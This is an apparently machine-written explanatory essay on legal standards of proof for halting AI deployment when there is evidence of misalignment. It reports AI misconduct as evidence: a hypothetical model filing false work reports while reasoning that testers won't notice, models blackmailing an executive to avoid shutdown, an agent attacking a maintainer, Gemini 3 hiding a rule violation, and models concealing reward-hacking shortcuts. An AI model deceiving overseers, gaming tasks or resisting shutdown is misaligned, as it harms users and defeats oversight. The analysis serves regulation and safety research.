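# Standards of proof for halting AI deployment on evidence of misalignment

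## Who must prove what, and how surely

Standards of proof for halting AI deployment are rules for deciding, on incomplete evidence, whether a company must stop offering or using an AI model. They matter most where the concern is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Tests can find signs of misalignment without proving it, since the same behavior often has an innocent explanation. A halt is any order or decision that suspends, restricts or withdraws a model's deployment, or its use inside the company that built it. Regulators have little experience ordering halts, so most of the vocabulary comes from their much greater experience with drugs, chemicals and reactors, and from the courts' even greater experience with people who may be dangerous.

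In an imaginary case, a developer has had a model on the market for four months. An outside team gives the model 200 office tasks and asks it to report on its work. In 14 reports the model describes checks it never ran, and in three of those cases it writes in its reasoning that the testers are unlikely to notice. The developer replies that this is an artifact of the tests, because the tool for running the checks was broken and the report form had no box for "could not complete". Nobody has reported any harm. The regulator receives the team's findings and the developer's reply on Tuesday and must decide by Friday whether to order the model off the market.

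Two officials may well agree about what happened in the tests, even if one thinks 14 false reports are plenty and the other thinks they prove nothing. They can still differ about who has to do the convincing, how sure the regulator must be, or what exactly the evidence should establish. Arguing over whether there is "enough evidence" mixes these three questions together.

### The proposition

A regulator can show that a model poses a material risk without knowing whether it is misaligned, because misalignment is a tendency in the model, while risk concerns the consequences of using it. Suppose the regulator puts the chance at 40% that the false reports reflect a settled tendency, one that would also appear in ordinary use. That is too low to show that the model is probably misaligned. But the same estimate supports a finding of material risk if the software handles a company's payroll, since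 most people would call a 40% chance that it misreports its own work material.

The regulator might instead rely on the claim that nobody has shown the model to be safe. This is a claim about the developer's file, so an official could establish it within days by reading the file and finding a gap in the safety evidence. Although the regulator still formally carries the burden of proof, the developer must in practice prove safety, so a legislature that adopts this wording shifts the burden even if it doesn't mean to.

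American courts have long had to distinguish a condition from the danger it may cause. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered civil commitment, in which a state confines a person to a mental hospital. Frank Addington's mother had petitioned to have him confined indefinitely. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was probably dangerous. The jury answered separate questions about his illness and his need for hospitalization, and the Court noted that Texas had no interest in confining a mentally ill person who posed no danger. It also warned against committing someone on "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". Fourteen unusual reports out of 200 raise the same concern, although testers can run a model again thousands of times under varied conditions, and psychiatrists could not do the same with Addington.

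### The burden

Lawyers used to apply the phrase "burden of proof" to two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the Friday case, the test transcripts probably satisfy the regulator's burden of production. The developer then has to produce something in reply, such as a rerun of the same tasks with a working tool, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party that bore it at the start.

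The rule for breaking a tie can decide a case, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, miners and dock workers claiming disability benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won his benefits partly through that rule. Six justices struck it down. They relied on the *Administrative Procedure Act* of 1946, which governs federal agencies' procedures and places the "burden of proof" on the proponent, meaning whoever asks the agency for a rule or order (5 U.S.C. § 556(d)). The majority took this to mean the burden of persuasion, so a worker seeking benefits, as the proponent of the award, loses if the evidence is tied.

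An AI regulator that wanted to resolve ties in favor of caution would meet the same obstacle. In a formal hearing on a halt, the regulator is the proponent of the order and so bears the burden of proof, which it could not shift to the developer through its own rule if that rule conflicts with the Act. Congress could, because the Act makes an exception for other statutes. Congress could also take the milder step of creating a presumption, as it did for miners and dock workers whose claims were hard to prove. A statute might, for example, treat a documented deception as genuine until the developer rebuts it.

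The default rule on who bears the burden of proof, in section 556 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, applies only to formal hearings, where parties present evidence on a record and cross-examine witnesses. A decision to halt deployment made in three days on the basis of two documents would very likely fall outside it. Whoever drafts the power to order such a halt therefore needs to state who bears the burden, or courts will have to decide later.

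It is also not always obvious who the proponent is. In 1945, two New York bar groups complained that the proponent in a licensing hearing would seem to be the applicant if the order grants the license, and the agency if the order refuses it. Justice Souter quoted their complaint in his dissent in *Greenwich Collieries*. The majority saw no difficulty in making a license applicant carry the burden of persuasion, though it cited a Senate report according to which no agency may "stand mute and arbitrarily disbelieve credible evidence" from an applicant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids the problem by naming both parties in its rule *Burden of proof*, which places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer orders otherwise.

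The form of the law therefore matters a great deal for AI. Developers who need permission to deploy a model can expect to carry the burden of proof, because they are the ones asking for something. If they can deploy without permission, the regulator has to ask for a halt, and the developer wins if the same 14 reports leave the evidence evenly balanced.

### The level of certainty

A standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before finding for the party that bears the burden of persuasion. US law has several, which can be roughly ranked. Adequate evidence is a low standard. Federal procurement rules, in a passage that the IRS's *Definition of a Commercial Item* reproduces, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that someone did, or failed to do, a particular thing. Preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, means more likely than not.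 Courts require clear and convincing evidence, often taken to mean highly probable, before the government may take away a person's citizenship, and some states require it to prove fraud. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the criminal standard.

*Spotting a Preponderance* (Callen, 2018) sets out the conventional view of the preponderance standard, under which a claim is proved if the evidence makes it more probable than not. Suppose the regulator assigns 40% to a settled tendency to deceive, 35% to the broken tool and 25% to some cause that nobody has thought of. Deception is then the best single explanation, but the regulator still loses because 40% is not more than half. The legal scholars Pardo and Allen, whose work Callen discusses, favor a comparative reading of the test, which would give the regulator a better chance. With AI models, the probability of a cause nobody has thought of may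 be large, so the choice between these readings could decide real cases.

Several standards exist because decision-makers make mistakes, which harm one side or the other. A standard serves, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Addington*, "to allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Under preponderance, the two sides share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes nearly all of it. For civil commitment, the Court chose clear and convincing evidence because wrongful confinement would injure the individual far more than a mistaken release would injure the state. It rejected the reasonable doubt standard because it thought psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet it.

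With AI, the two errors are a false halt, which stops a model that was safe enough to deploy, and a missed danger, which leaves a dangerous model in use. Decision theorists have a formula for setting the threshold according to how much harm each error does. The Court raised the standard in Addington's case because his liberty was at stake, and a company's interest in selling a product is much weaker. The Court's second step applies more directly to AI. If model testing cannot deliver near-certainty, a rule that requires it would prevent any halt.

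The justices acknowledged that no one knew much about how these phrases affected actual decisions. They had found no study comparing how juries apply all three higher standards, and they suspected that people understand the middle one least.

If Congress does not specify a standard of proof, formal agency hearings use preponderance of the evidence, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had found that a mutual fund manager broke antifraud and other rules, and it permanently barred him from working with any investment adviser. Steadman argued that the SEC needed clear and convincing evidence because the sanction was severe and proof of intent to defraud is usually circumstantial. A developer facing a halt could make nearly the same arguments, since evidence that a model meant to deceive is also circumstantial. Seven justices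 rejected Steadman's arguments, holding that Congress had chosen preponderance in the Administrative Procedure Act and that the Court had no role in judging whether that choice was wise. Justice Powell, in dissent, pointed out that many criminal penalties are lighter than the loss of a profession. Steadman had made no constitutional claim, so the majority did not have to address one.

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court restated the general rule that civil cases require proof by a preponderance of the evidence. The exceptions are when a statute or the Constitution requires more or, in rare cases, when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as removing citizenship. An order to take a product off the market does not much resemble such an action. The workers also argued that the employer should meet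 a higher standard because it controlled much of the evidence, but the Court rejected that argument. AI developers control the model, the training records and most of the logs, but the decision suggests that this alone would not lead a court to demand more than a preponderance from them.

The table shows the results of several combinations in the Friday case, with the regulator's estimate held at 40%. The law sets no percentage for adequate evidence or clear and convincing evidence, so the results for those two standards are matters of judgment.

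| Proposition | Who must persuade | Standard | Result on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | Regulator | Adequate evidence | Probably a halt |
| The model is misaligned | Regulator | Preponderance | No halt |
| The model poses a material risk | Regulator | Preponderance | Halt, if a 40% chance of such a tendency counts as material |
| The model is not misaligned | Developer | Preponderance | No halt |
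| The model is not misaligned | Developer | Clear and convincing | Halt |

Moving the burden to the developer makes no difference here if the standard stays at preponderance, because the burden then decides only ties, and 40% is not a tie. It makes a large difference if the standard is also raised. People who call for "shifting the burden to developers" usually want a higher standard too, but don't mention it.

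Reasonable assurance, a phrase from nuclear licensing that now appears in debates on AI, does not fit on the ladder because it includes both a level of confidence and the claim to be proved. It means justified confidence, short of certainty, that a system is acceptably safe, and usually the applicant has to show it. It therefore fills two columns of the table, whereas officials can apply "more likely than not" to any claim, including the claim that the model is dangerous. A bill that requires "reasonable assurance" without specifying how sure the regulator must be that the assurance is reasonable leaves part of the standard undefined.

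### Proof and review

A developer that loses before the agency may go to court. The court will apply a standard of review, which is how closely it checks the agency's decision. The standard of proof is how sure the agency had to be. In *Concrete Pipe* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court had to interpret a pension statute that mixed the two kinds of standard. An employer could overturn certain findings by showing, by a preponderance, that they were unreasonable or clearly erroneous. The Court called this incoherent and compared it to requiring a prosecutor to prove each element "probably true beyond a reasonable doubt". It resolved the problem by reading the provision as an ordinary preponderance burden on the employer.

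Courts usually review findings of fact for "substantial evidence", a much weaker standard than its name suggests. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the threshold "is not high" and that the evidence must be more than a scintilla, enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate. The government's expert had testified that the economy had 240,000 jobs of one suitable kind and 120,000 of another, but declined to hand over the private surveys behind those numbers. The Court held that such testimony can still be substantial evidence, although withholding the data may count against an expert in a particular case. This could matter for AI because evaluators often keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them.

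Courts can defer to an agency on more than the raw facts. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), an asylum case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same lenient review to the agency's judgment on whether the facts amounted to persecution. That ruling interpreted immigration law, and a court might treat an AI statute differently. If a court did follow it, an agency's view that 14 undisputed transcripts amount to misalignment would get the same deference.

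The court does not reweigh the evidence, so in the Friday case it could uphold either a halt or a decision not to halt. A regulator's victory in court is therefore poor evidence that the model was misaligned.

The term "substantial evidence" also needs care because it has several legal meanings. The Supreme Court found in *Steadman* that it has two within the Administrative Procedure Act. In the section on hearings, it requires the agency to decide by a preponderance of the evidence, while in the section on judicial review, it sets the low threshold for upholding the agency's action. In drug law, it means the evidence a manufacturer must provide to show that its product works.

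## How the costs of error set the level of proof

The U.S. Supreme Court's idea in *Addington*, that a standard of proof should reflect the harm each kind of mistake does, has a simple arithmetic form. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would do serious harm if it stayed in use. Let C_F be the cost of a false halt and C_M the cost of a missed danger. A regulator who leaves the model on the market makes a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so that choice has an expected cost of p × C_M. A regulator who halts it makes a mistake only if the model is safe, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Halting is the better choice when

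p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false halt | Halt if p exceeds | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 91% | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| One third | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Equal | 50% | Preponderance |
| 1.5 times | 40% | None |
| 50 times | 2% | None |

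Preponderance therefore suits cases where the two mistakes are equally bad. A regulator who demands 75% certainty is treating a false halt as three times as bad as a missed danger, which few people would defend if the model could do serious harm. In the Friday case, the regulator's estimate of 40% fell short of preponderance. Under the formula, 40% is enough to justify a halt for anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than one and a half times as bad as a false halt.

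The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. According to the course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, his rule was to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty person and Di that of convicting an innocent one. This is the same formula in different letters. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) uses the formula to convert William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer, into a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Kaplan did not want judges to give jurors a number, partly because the right number would vary with the crime and even with the defendant.

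Judges' own numbers are surprisingly close to these. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, put preponderance at 54% on average, clear and convincing evidence at 73% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90%. The weakest of the six standards in the survey, the reasonable suspicion that police need to stop someone briefly, averaged 42%, although the answers varied widely. None of these standards is close to 2%. A legislature that wants a threshold that low would do better to put it in the claim to be proved, for example by requiring the regulator to show by a preponderance of the evidence that the model has at least a 2% chance of causing a stated harm.

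### Counting the costs

Either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes, but the formula includes only the two mistakes. Kaplan's critics, including the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, objected to this omission. Günther replies that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal are equally just, so both can count as zero. That may work for criminal trials, but even a correct halt deprives customers of a product they found useful.

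The solution is to measure each mistake against the right decision in the same situation. In *Burden of Proof* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2012), Louis Kaplow does this by subtracting the benefits of a harmful activity from its harm. Suppose the payroll software in the Friday case brings its users $10 million in benefits and would, if dangerous, also do $60 million of harm. A missed danger then costs a net $50 million and a false halt costs $10 million, so the threshold is 10/60, or about 17%. When the benefits are the same whether or not the model is dangerous, the threshold is the benefit divided by the harm.

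High stakes alone do not justify a high standard of proof. As Kaplow points out, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor does not change where the standard should be set. A developer who says that a halt would cost billions has left out the harm the model could do if it stayed deployed, and a model with enough customers to make a halt that expensive can probably do more harm as well.

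A threshold below 50% can be fair, even though the regulator will often halt a model that is probably safe, because a halt need not be a punishment. Günther's own account rules out such thresholds for criminal trials because a false conviction always inflicts a punishment that the defendant did not deserve. But people evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are probably false, and the evacuation doesn't imply that the landlord did anything wrong.

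### A halt of 45 days

The formula assumes the regulator makes a final decision, but many halts are temporary and leave time for testing. Suppose the model would otherwise stay on the market for two years, and each mistake causes a loss of 100 units over that time. The threshold for a permanent halt is then 50%, and the regulator's 40% is below it. Halting a safe model for 45 days, about 6% of that period, causes a loss of only about 6 units.

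Meanwhile, the outside team reruns the tasks with a working tool. The table gives the expected cost of four choices, assuming that the team's tests flag nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones, and that the regulator follows the result.

| Choice on Friday | If dangerous | If safe | At p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on the market, no more tests | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Withdraw for good | 0 | 100 | 60 |
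| Halt for 45 days, test, then decide | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13 |
| Leave on the market for 45 days, test, then decide | 15.4 | 9.4 | 11.8 |

When the probability of misalignment is between about 15% and 90%, a short halt for testing has a lower expected loss than either leaving the model in use or withdrawing it permanently. Permanent withdrawal requires a higher probability because it gives up the chance to correct a mistake. The possibility of learning more therefore replaces a single 50% threshold with a lower one for the short halt and a higher one for permanent withdrawal.

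Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which addresses companies adopting AI, states the general rule that a firm facing an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should usually demand more than a positive expected profit before committing. It also warns that a staged decision is a real option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the downside and a meaningful decision at the end. A 45-day halt fails this test if officials renew it automatically, and it then amounts to a permanent halt on 15% certainty.

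The last row of the table is a problem for supporters of halts. If the same tests can go ahead while the model stays on sale, the halt adds no information. It only prevents 45 days of possible harm and loses 45 days of benefits, which puts the threshold back at 50%. The low threshold for a short halt therefore needs another justification, such as that the developer would not cooperate with the tests while the model is on sale, or that a dangerous model could do lasting damage quickly. If such a model would do 30 units of harm in the first 45 days instead of 6, halting during the tests is better once p exceeds 6/36, or about 17%.

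Some harms are discovered only when people use a model. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that this is generally a reason to adopt AI faster, especially if society can reverse the adoption, because regulators then discover problems sooner. The false reports in the Friday case turned up in tests, so a halt would do little to slow learning about them. It would slow learning more if the worry were, say, that accountants gradually stop checking the software's work.

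A regulator can also choose something between a full halt and full release, whereas a court must find a defendant guilty or not guilty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who is more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. In this model, a two-stage rule produces the best outcome. The regulator first either allows release or requires a trial with a limited group of users, and after a trial it decides between wider release and withdrawal. Taxes on expected or actual harm do not produce the best outcome, because the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. The paper treats Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a trial. For the payroll model, a trial might be limited to 50 client companies whose accountants check every payment.

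A halt of 45 days is long enough to learn about a model but probably too short to make it safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies much longer pauses in AI development, which are worthwhile only if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. In his main scenario, which uses the judgments of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk of catastrophe. At that rate, 45 days would cut the risk by about 30%, but nobody has measured the real rate. Gan also notes that pausing development does not reduce the danger from models already in use.

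Opponents of regulation also use option value. *The Value of Waiting*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, treats new rules as the commitment and recommends waiting to see where problems arise. This is a reasonable argument against detailed rules that would be hard to repeal, but it is much weaker against a power to order short halts, since a regulator can hold that power without using it.

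### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow's main argument is that, for much of the law, the formula is based on the wrong considerations. A rule that punishes past acts matters mainly because people change their behavior in anticipation of it. Lowering the standard of proof increases the expected penalty for harmful acts, which deters some of them. It also increases the expected penalty for innocent acts that look similar, which discourages, or "chills", some of those. The best standard is the one at which a small further change would do as much harm as good. This depends on how many people would change their behavior and how harmful or beneficial their acts are, and hardly at all on whether the defendant probably did it.

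The right standard therefore need not correspond to any particular probability of guilt. If the harmful acts are minor and hard to deter, and much useful activity resembles them, Kaplow would require very strong evidence. If the acts are disastrous and easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk, he would accept weak evidence. He also shows that a stricter standard can backfire, because more people then engage in the innocent activity and end up in court, and the cases that barely meet the new standard may involve innocent people more often than before.

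The formula still applies to halts, because Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing drivers, approving drugs and permitting mergers. In those decisions the truth about the case matters directly, and he again multiplies probabilities by costs. He writes that an examiner should need a different degree of confidence to license an ordinary driver than to license someone who will transport hazardous substances. Statisticians have worked out similar trade-offs for drug trials. Kaplow also insists that such decisions take account of how common harmful cases are, as doctors do when they interpret a test. Nobody knows that base rate for AI models, which is one reason to treat the 40% in the Friday case as rough.

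Halting an AI model is mostly about future conduct, but not entirely, since developers will adapt to the rule. Kaplow treats the revocation of a license as a similar mixed case, in which the best standard is a weighted average of the two calculations. A low threshold would give developers a reason to test more carefully before release. It might also discourage them from giving outsiders access or keeping records of a model's reasoning, if 14 bad transcripts can get a product halted. The risk of discouraging access and record-keeping is an argument for a somewhat higher threshold than the formula gives, at least where the evidence comes from testing that the developer allowed voluntarily. Nobody seems to have measured how large this deterrent effect is.

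### Extreme stakes

When the possible harm is enormous, the formula makes the evidence irrelevant. If a missed danger is a million times as harmful as a false halt, the threshold is about 0.0001%. No test could show that a powerful model's risk is below that, so the regulator would have to halt every such model, whether it had 14 false reports or a perfect record.

One reply is that the losses from halting and from not halting are both bounded. A false halt can also do grave harm, for instance if hospitals or security teams depend on the model. Cass Sunstein makes a similar point against strong versions of the precautionary principle. A regulator can also cap the probability of catastrophe without putting a value on the loss. According to Li Gan, the AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors hold each leading company to an existential risk of at most 1% a month. That cap would still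 allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and the assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

Proof of safety is out of reach mainly when a harm is rare, more than when it is large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same cost ratio to the decision to deploy. Suppose that an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the regulator starts from even odds. If the tests must distinguish a 1% failure rate from a rate half as high, a model would need to pass 915 independent tests without a failure to justify deployment. Raising the cost ratio from 100 to a million only triples that number. But if the failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, the model would need to pass 92,097 tests, even at the original ratio.

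A second reply is to require a minimum of evidence before weighing the costs of error. The regulator would need a finding that makes this particular model more suspect than models in general, a requirement much like a burden of production. The 14 reports would qualify, unlike a general worry about advanced AI. The requirement also protects against abuse, because officials with a threshold of 0.0001% could shut down any company they disliked. Kaplow considers the danger that governments will go after their opponents one of the better reasons for demanding strong proof. However, a model that can hide its aims might never produce the minimum evidence.

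The best reply, in most cases, is to ask what people will use instead. Suppose that the customers of a halted model switch to another one, which is dangerous in the same way with probability q. Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do and S the cost of switching. Leaving the first model in use has an expected cost of p × H, while halting it costs q × H + S. Halting is then better when

p − q > S / H.

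However large the harm H is, the regulator should not halt a model that is no more likely to be dangerous than its replacement. If the alternatives have a 3% chance of being dangerous, a model at 3% should stay on the market and one at 40% should come off, provided that the cost of switching is less than 37% of H. This comparison is biased against models that an outside team has examined closely, because they will tend to look worse than untested rivals. If all the available models share the same danger, comparing them will not reveal it.

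### Disputed costs and foreign costs

No official figure exists for the cost ratio. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems statistically, notes that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI. Aviation, by contrast, has a standard of one in a billion. Developers and regulators will also disagree about the costs in each case.

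People who disagree about how bad each kind of error is may not need to settle the argument. If one side thinks a missed danger is five times as bad as a false halt and the other thinks it is 50 times as bad, the first should favor a halt when the probability of misalignment is above about 17%, and the second when it is above about 2%. If the estimated probability is 40%, both should favor a halt, and if it is 1%, neither should. The disagreement matters only when the estimate falls between the two thresholds, so it is worth calculating both before arguing about which is right.

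Losses in other countries are harder to deal with. If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false halt, but 80% of that harm would happen abroad, a regulator who counts only domestic harm will use a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 9% instead of 2%, and will leave too many dangerous models in use. A regulator in a country that imports its AI might instead halt too many safe models, because the developer's lost profits fall elsewhere. A halt may also send customers to a foreign model that the regulator cannot control, in which case q in the comparison above should be the risk of that model.

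### Fact-finders and numbers

Many legal scholars doubt that anyone decides cases this way, and one American judge called the attempt to put a number on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), argue that judges and jurors compare the parties' stories and choose the one that makes the most sense of the evidence. They also object that Kaplow's scheme would need an essentially infinite amount of information about the harms and benefits of each activity. Tribe argued more broadly in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that even if mathematics made trials more accurate, it would conflict too much with other values to be in general use.

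Including numbers in a standard does seem to change what people decide, though. A 1990 review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, describes the kind of comparison between standards that the Supreme Court could not find when it decided *Addington*. Stricter standards reduced the number of verdicts for plaintiffs, as intended, when the jury instructions included probabilities, but not when they defined the standards in words alone. This is evidence about jurors, not technical agencies, but it suggests that a phrase such as "clear and convincing" may not by itself produce the caution that a legislature wants.

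A legislature can use the formula and its cost estimates to choose between standards without binding officials to the formula, leaving them to decide which explanation of the evidence is most plausible. It should still be careful about how many separate findings it requires. Allen and Stein describe a contract case in which the plaintiff must prove two independent claims, each with a probability of 70%. The probability that both are true is 49%, so on a strict reading the plaintiff loses. A statute that required the regulator to prove separately that a model is deceptive and that its deception would cause serious harm could defeat a fairly strong case in the same way.

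## What evidence of misalignment can and cannot prove

To apply the formula for a halt, a regulator has to estimate the probability that the model is dangerous from findings about it. A finding raises that probability only if dangerous models produce it more often than safe ones do. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more often.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 comparable models are dangerous, so the probability that a model is dangerous before any testing (the prior) is 5%. In a test, 20 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones file false reports. These rates are 40% and 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Of the 115 models that file false reports, 20 are dangerous, or about 17%. The calculation is quicker in odds. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

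The model in the example is still probably safe, although a 17% chance that it is dangerous is just enough for the 45-day halt described earlier, which had a threshold of about 15%. People often conclude instead that the chance is 90%, because only one safe model in ten would do such a thing. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Raising the probability from 5% to the 40% that the regulator assumed in the Friday case would require evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe.

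Nobody knows these numbers for real models. Researchers can estimate half of the ratio, how often a test catches a misaligned model, by running the test on "model organisms", which are models they deliberately train to misbehave in a known way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions earlier model organisms with hidden objectives and others with deceptive behavior that survived safety training. The other half, how often the test flags a safe model, is harder to estimate because it requires models that everyone agrees are safe.

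### Fourteen reports, one finding

If the broken tool produced one of the 14 false reports, it probably produced the rest, so together they are closer to one finding than to 14. A regulator who treated them as separate findings, each with a ratio of 4, would multiply the odds by more than 268 million.

A second batch of the same tests has the same weakness. If it were independent of the first, another set of false reports would raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 17% to 46%. But suppose the tool is still broken and the setup hasn't changed, so 80% of the safe models that failed the first batch fail again, as do 90% of the dangerous ones. The new ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 19%.

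A rerun with a working tool and a box for "could not complete" gives much stronger evidence because it removes the innocent explanation. The table is based on the same assumption as before, that such a rerun flags nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones.

| Added to the file | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 5% |
| False reports in the first batch | 4 | 17% |
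| False reports in a second batch, tool still broken | 1.1 | 19% |
| False reports again, with a working tool | 9 | 68% |

The last figure meets the preponderance standard but is slightly below the 73% that judges, on average, associate with clear and convincing evidence.

### Constructed tests

Much of the evidence of misalignment comes from scenarios that testers build to see whether a model will misbehave. A well-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Each of 16 models managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. The testers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

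A rate of 96% is the frequency of one behavior under one set of conditions, not the probability that the model is dangerous. Those conditions may never arise in a payroll office. Rival developers' models behaved in much the same way, so the result also gives a regulator little reason to withdraw one model and leave the others on the market. The result is still some evidence that the models' training had not ruled out serious misconduct when a model's goal conflicts with the rules.

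The innocent explanation is that the models were following a story that pointed toward blackmail. Testers can check this by changing one element at a time. If they keep the affair but remove the threat of a shutdown, a model that is only following the story should still blackmail the executive fairly often, while one that is protecting itself should stop. They can also add an honest way to avoid the shutdown and see whether the model takes it.

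Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers and presents the results as what turns up when "we actively look for substantial agentic misalignment". Searching this way is sensible for discovering problems, but it cannot show how common they are. One blackmail attempt in five scenarios is much more worrying than one in 5,000, so a regulator should also ask how many scenarios produced no misalignment.

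### Ordinary use

Misconduct in ordinary use is harder to dismiss as an artifact of a test. Anthropic mentions an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A possible innocent explanation is that whoever set up the agent told it to be combative. An investigator could test this explanation by obtaining the agent's instructions and running the same model with neutral ones.

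A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes a case closer to the Friday one. The model was running in an agent from an official tutorial, and nobody was trying to trick it. When a tool returned an unexpected response, Gemini 3 noted in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user.

Examples of misaligned behavior in conversations that users post online are some evidence that the behavior occurs outside contrived scenarios. They are a poor guide to how often it occurs, because people post startling conversations far more often than dull ones. A random sample of ordinary use would provide an estimate of the rate, but the developer usually holds those records, and customers may not want a regulator to read them.

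### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Friday case, the model wrote three times in its reasoning that the testers were unlikely to notice. These notes are the most damaging evidence in the file, because a broken tool could explain a false report but hardly explains them.

A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of why it did something. Models sometimes settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found such rationalization in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on. Both models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that a regulator needs a figure for the particular model in question. Testers can also delete an incriminating remark from the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model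 still makes false reports at the same rate, the remark probably did not cause them.

Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than incriminating reasoning, especially if the developer has trained the model on how its reasoning looks. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for discussing shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

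Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more frequent. A regulator who counted only the words would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the words stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

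These figures allow a rough likelihood ratio. If honest solutions never mention a shortcut, reasoning that mentions none would divide the odds that a solution is a shortcut by about nine at the start of the run, but by less than three at the end. A regulator who receives innocent-looking reasoning should therefore ask whether the developer ever penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

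### Measurements inside the model

Interpretability researchers fit simple formulas, called probes, to a model's internal activity to predict things such as whether a prompt comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. An AUROC of 0.7 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe rates the test prompt as more likely to be a test 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

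That is enough to show that the models register some difference, but a probe of this quality would provide only weak evidence against a particular model. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so a deception probe no better than this would raise a prior of 5% to about 9%.

A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies its target. If test prompts are tidier than real ones, for instance, a probe might respond to the tidiness, and a "deception" probe might respond to any talk of secrets. To check, researchers can suppress or strengthen the internal signal and see whether the behavior changes. If the false reports continue after they suppress the supposed deception signal, the probe was probably measuring something else. Despite these problems, probes are attractive because they can detect things that a model never writes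 down.

### Models that recognize tests

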